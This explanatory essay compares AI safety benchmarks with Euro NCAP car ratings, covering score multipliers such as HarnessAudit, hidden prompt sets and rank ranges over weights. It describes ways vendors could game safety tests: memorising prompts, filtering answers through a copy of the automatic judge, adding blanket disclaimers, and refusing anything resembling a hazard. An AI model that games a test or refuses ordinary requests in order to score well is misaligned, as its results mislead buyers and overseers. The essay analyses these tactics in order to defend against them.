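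Carmakers can target a minimum score quite accurately. Euro NCAP's *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025) requires them to submit predicted results for some parts of the assessment. Under the 2026 rules, a stage score of 79.879 is rounded down to 79, so a car can miss a minimum score by a fraction of a point.

Among the 16 cars rated in the July, September and November rounds, four scored between 70 and 74 per cent in Crash Avoidance, just above the minimum for five stars, and one scored between 65 and 69. The pattern is consistent with bunching, but 16 cars are far too few to establish it. The scores could also cluster there because manufacturers use similar sensors.

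Sampling noise leads careful vendors to aim above the minimum score, especially on short tests. To have a 95 per cent chance of reaching a minimum of 0.70, a model needs a true safe rate of about 0.79 if the test has 50 prompts, but only about 0.72 if it has 1,000. A short test also gives vendors below the minimum a better chance of passing by luck.

When most products reach the top grade, it no longer helps buyers choose between them. In November 2025, under the previous rules, 18 of 23 new models earned five stars, and Euro NCAP (2025) told readers to use the percentage scores to find the best. Printing those scores beside the grade also gives a vendor some reason to keep improving a product after it has passed.

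### Multiplying by a safety score

A rating body that wants to avoid a sharp line can multiply the rest of the score by a safety score. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in HarnessAudit, which tests AI agents together with their *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and passes messages between agents. Their 210 tasks are ordinary requests in areas such as finance and healthcare, with limits on what each agent may open or share. The score for a task is

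score = safety adherence × (0.70 × task completion + 0.15 × valid actions + 0.15 × stability)

Safety adherence is the average of three scores for whether the agents respect limits on tools, on resources such as files, and on sharing information. Stability measures how well the system copes with prompt injections, unclear goals and technical errors. As with the completeness score in VAHBench, the total cannot exceed the multiplier.

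| Model (harness) | Safety adherence | Task completion | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (OpenClaw) | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K2.6 (OpenClaw) | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Claude Code) | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (OpenClaw) | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.21 |

(The paper's text gives the best overall score as 0.32, but 0.41 is the figure that agrees with the formula.)

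Multiplying the scores prevents two simple ways of gaming the result. An agent that completes every task by ignoring its limits scores close to zero, and so does one that stays safe by doing nothing. Liu and colleagues found that violations increased with the number of actions an agent took, so a safety score alone would favour inactive agents.

They call safety adherence a "gate" but set no minimum for it. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code had almost the same overall score as Kimi K2.6, although its safety adherence was 16 points lower, because it completed far more tasks. A buyer who sees only the overall scores, 0.29 and 0.30, would miss this difference. A high score on one part of safety can also make up for a low score on another, because the safety score is a plain average. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex scored 0.36 on tools, 0.14 on resources and 0.52 on information sharing, for an average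 of 0.34. Its overall score of 0.23 put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw. If the formula used the lowest of the three safety scores instead of their average, Claude would be ahead, with about 0.11 to GPT-5.4's 0.09.

GPT-5.4 rates the open-ended parts of the test, including stability, and is also one of the models tested. This conflict of interest affects the safety multiplier less because fixed rules detect the violations.

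### Who picks the tests and the version

Minimum scores and multipliers work only if the vendor cannot leave out the category it would fail. The rating body therefore has to choose which version of the product to test, fix the list of tests and run all of them, as the creators of HELM Safety did. AILuminate's standard is less strict. Ghosh and colleagues say that those who apply it can switch off two categories, sexual content and specialised advice, to suit the application. For example, a test of a chatbot for adults could omit sexual content.

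Euro NCAP's rules for choosing which cars to test address several tactics that AI vendors can use. A manufacturer can nominate its own model and pay for the tests, as can a member organisation or a third party. If a model is still unrated six months after the first registrations, a member can take over and have it tested, so a carmaker cannot count on keeping a weak car out of the ratings.

Euro NCAP normally tests a model's best-selling variant, no matter who pays for the test. For the basic rating, it counts safety equipment only if it comes as standard on the whole model range. Equipment that needs a paid subscription does not count. The test cars must match those on sale, and the laboratory checks their software version before testing. If Euro NCAP finds prototype parts, it repeats the test and chooses the manufacturer's next two models under stricter rules.

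A carmaker also cannot keep repeating a test until it gets a good result. To earn a retest after a poor performance, it has to find the cause, change the production line and arrange to update the cars already sold. A later reassessment under the same protocol replaces the earlier result only if at least one stage score rises by 10 per cent or more. These rules accept real improvements but make it hard for a carmaker to benefit from chance, whereas an AI vendor can easily do so by publishing the best of several model versions.

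#### Optional safety equipment

Some carmakers sell their best safety technology as an extra. Euro NCAP lets them show a second rating for a car with an optional *safety pack*, on four main conditions:

- The basic rating has to be three or four stars, and the pack has to raise it.
- The pack may contain only technology for Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance.
- At least half the cars sold, on average, must have the pack.
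- Advertising must show the basic rating as well, except in countries where the pack is standard.

The CUPRA Raval has four stars as standard and five with its optional pack, which raises Safe Driving from 58 to 72 per cent and Crash Avoidance from 66 to 77. An AI vendor could similarly sell a filter that blocks prompt injections. If the filter raised Model A's safe rate in that category from 0.40 to 0.75, Model A would pass the 0.70 floor only with the filter. If half its customers bought the filter, the average safe rate across customers would be 0.575, still below the floor. The basic rating should therefore remain the main one, even when a popular option performs well.

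#### What control over the tests leaves open

Testing every variant would cost too much, so Euro NCAP lets similar ones share a rating. Its *Application of Star Rating Protocol* (2025) often allows a carmaker to use its own test data to show that another variant qualifies. The variant's scores must be within 10 per cent of the tested car's, and its overall rating must be no worse. Larger differences, such as a switch from a petrol engine to a battery, require official tests. Euro NCAP checks once a year that the hardware and software are unchanged, or that any changes meet the same criteria.

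A yearly review suits cars better than chatbots, because a vendor can update a chatbot many times a year without telling customers. An AI rating should name the exact model version, system settings and filters, and lapse when any of them changes in a way that could affect safety. Retesting fully after each update would be expensive, but a rating body could run a shorter test first and repeat the full set only if the results had changed.

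Control over the tests also gives the rating body more power, and vendors more reason to influence it. If the body forgets a category, no vendor has to worry about it. Payment may also create pressure. Euro NCAP normally lets the sponsor choose the laboratory, but no brand may use the same one more than three times in a row, and Euro NCAP has the final say. Requiring AI vendors to undergo an audit would provide much less protection if they could still choose the auditor, the tests and the model version.

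### Prompts the vendor has not seen

A vendor that knows the exact prompts can train its model on them. AILuminate therefore keeps its 12,000 official prompts secret and offers 12,000 others for practice. Ghosh and colleagues drew both sets at random from the same pool, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each. They published a tenth of the practice set and provide the rest on request. They also hold reserve prompts, which MLCommons can rotate into the official test and use to check for signs that a model has learned the old ones.

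Because the two sets come from one pool, a model that has not memorised the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. Suppose a model fails on 1 per cent of the practice prompts and 2 per cent of the official ones. If its results on different prompts are independent, the difference is more than six standard errors, which is strong evidence of memorisation. Within one hazard, with 1,000 prompts in each set, the same difference would be only 1.8 standard errors. The comparison is therefore good at detecting widespread memorisation but can miss memorisation confined to one hazard.

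A hidden test set drawn from the same pool as the practice set cannot detect a model that has learned the pool's style. Three suppliers each wrote about a third of the prompts, for two kinds of user: one who asks for harmful content directly, and one who adds a simple excuse, such as being a safety researcher. If a vendor trains its model on the practice set until it recognises these patterns, the model will do well on both sets but may still fail when real users write differently. The rating body would need prompts from a new source to detect this.

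Even when the prompts are hidden, vendors can still see the categories and the rules for judging responses. AILuminate's rules allow medical, legal, financial or electoral advice if the response includes a suitable disclaimer, and the people judging responses are instructed not to assess accuracy. A vendor could therefore add a disclaimer to every answer on these subjects and pass the category without improving the advice. Refusing anything that resembles a listed hazard would also work, unless the score includes a test of harmless requests. Since each AILuminate test is a single prompt and response, a vendor also knows that resistance to attacks spread over a long conversation will not affect the score.

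MLCommons also keeps the exact models in its automatic judge secret, because a vendor with a copy could use it to filter its own system's answers. The system could then get a perfect score by withholding every answer the judge would flag, including safe ones, while still giving harmful answers that the judge misses.

Hidden prompts become harder to keep secret each time the test runs. If the vendor hosts the model, the rating body has to send the prompts to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could record them. Contracts and reserve prompts reduce this risk, but new prompts cost money and may be harder or easier than the old ones. Secrecy also stops outsiders from checking the hidden prompts for mistakes, though an independent auditor could check them without giving vendors a copy.

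Euro NCAP also limits preparation by testing speed assistance on public roads. The BMW iX3 drove 2,000 kilometres through four countries and correctly identified 86 per cent of the changes in speed limit signs. BMW could not easily have tuned the system for each sign on the route, and better sign recognition helps drivers everywhere. Similarly, a safety test is harder to exploit when the easiest way to prepare for it is to make the model safer in general.

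### Ranks over a range of weights

None of these safeguards settles how much each category should count. Instead of defending one set of weights, a rating body can publish every model's category scores, which make up its *profile*, together with its best and worst rank over all the weights it considers reasonable. It would

1. set limits on each weight and explain them
2. calculate every model's rank for a large number of weight combinations within those limits
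3. print the best and worst rank beside the profile.

To compare just two models, it only has to check the extreme combinations. Under the arithmetic mean, Model A's lead over Model B is

0.18 × w₁ + 0.14 × w₂ − 0.30 × w₃

where the weights belong to harmful requests, privacy and prompt injection. This is a straight-line function of the weights, so its highest and lowest values lie at the corners of the permitted range. The same holds for the geometric mean if logarithms replace the safe rates.

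Suppose the rating body lets each weight differ from one third by up to ten percentage points. With weights of 43, 33 and 23 per cent (rounded), A leads B by 0.773 to 0.762 under the geometric mean. Swapping the weights for harmful requests and prompt injection puts B ahead by 0.742 to 0.646. The table adds Model C, which has safe rates of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.65.

| Mean | Permitted distance from equal weights | Model A: rank | Model B: rank | Model C: rank |
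|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | 5 points | 2 to 3 | 1 | 2 to 3 |
| Geometric | 10 points | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
| Arithmetic | 5 points | 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 10 points | 1 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |

When weights move by up to ten points, A and B change places under both means, so calling either one the safest model depends on weights that reasonable people could dispute. B ranks above C under any weights because it scores better in every category. If these ranges of ranks are published, A's vendor would gain nothing from moving a weight within the permitted limits, since the ranges already account for that choice.

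Some rankings stay the same even when the weights change a lot. The Škoda Peaq made headlines in November 2026 with a record 94 per cent for Crash Protection, while the Mercedes GLE scored 90. But the GLE scored nine points higher in both Safe Driving and Crash Avoidance, according to Tesla Mag's *94 % en cas de choc* (2026), and the two cars tied in Post-Crash Safety. With the weights Euro NCAP uses for its annual awards, which give half the total to Crash Protection, the GLE leads by 86.4 to 84.8. The Peaq would lead only if Crash Protection had more than 62 per cent of the weight, assuming Post-Crash Safety kept its 10 per cent and the other two stages shared the rest equally.

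The method's main drawback is that it often produces no winner, which disappoints buyers who wanted one number. A vendor can also advertise its best rank without its worst, so the rating body should require the two to appear together. Vendors may then lobby over the limits on the weights instead of the weights themselves. If the rating body used the geometric mean, for example, A would never come first under the five-point range, so its vendor would want the ten-point range.

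Rank ranges also don't account for sampling noise. Under the geometric mean, B ranks first for every set of weights within five points of equality, but its lead at equal weights is only 0.9 standard errors. The rating body would have to repeat the calculation with simulated test results to show how much the ranks could change through chance as well as the choice of weights.
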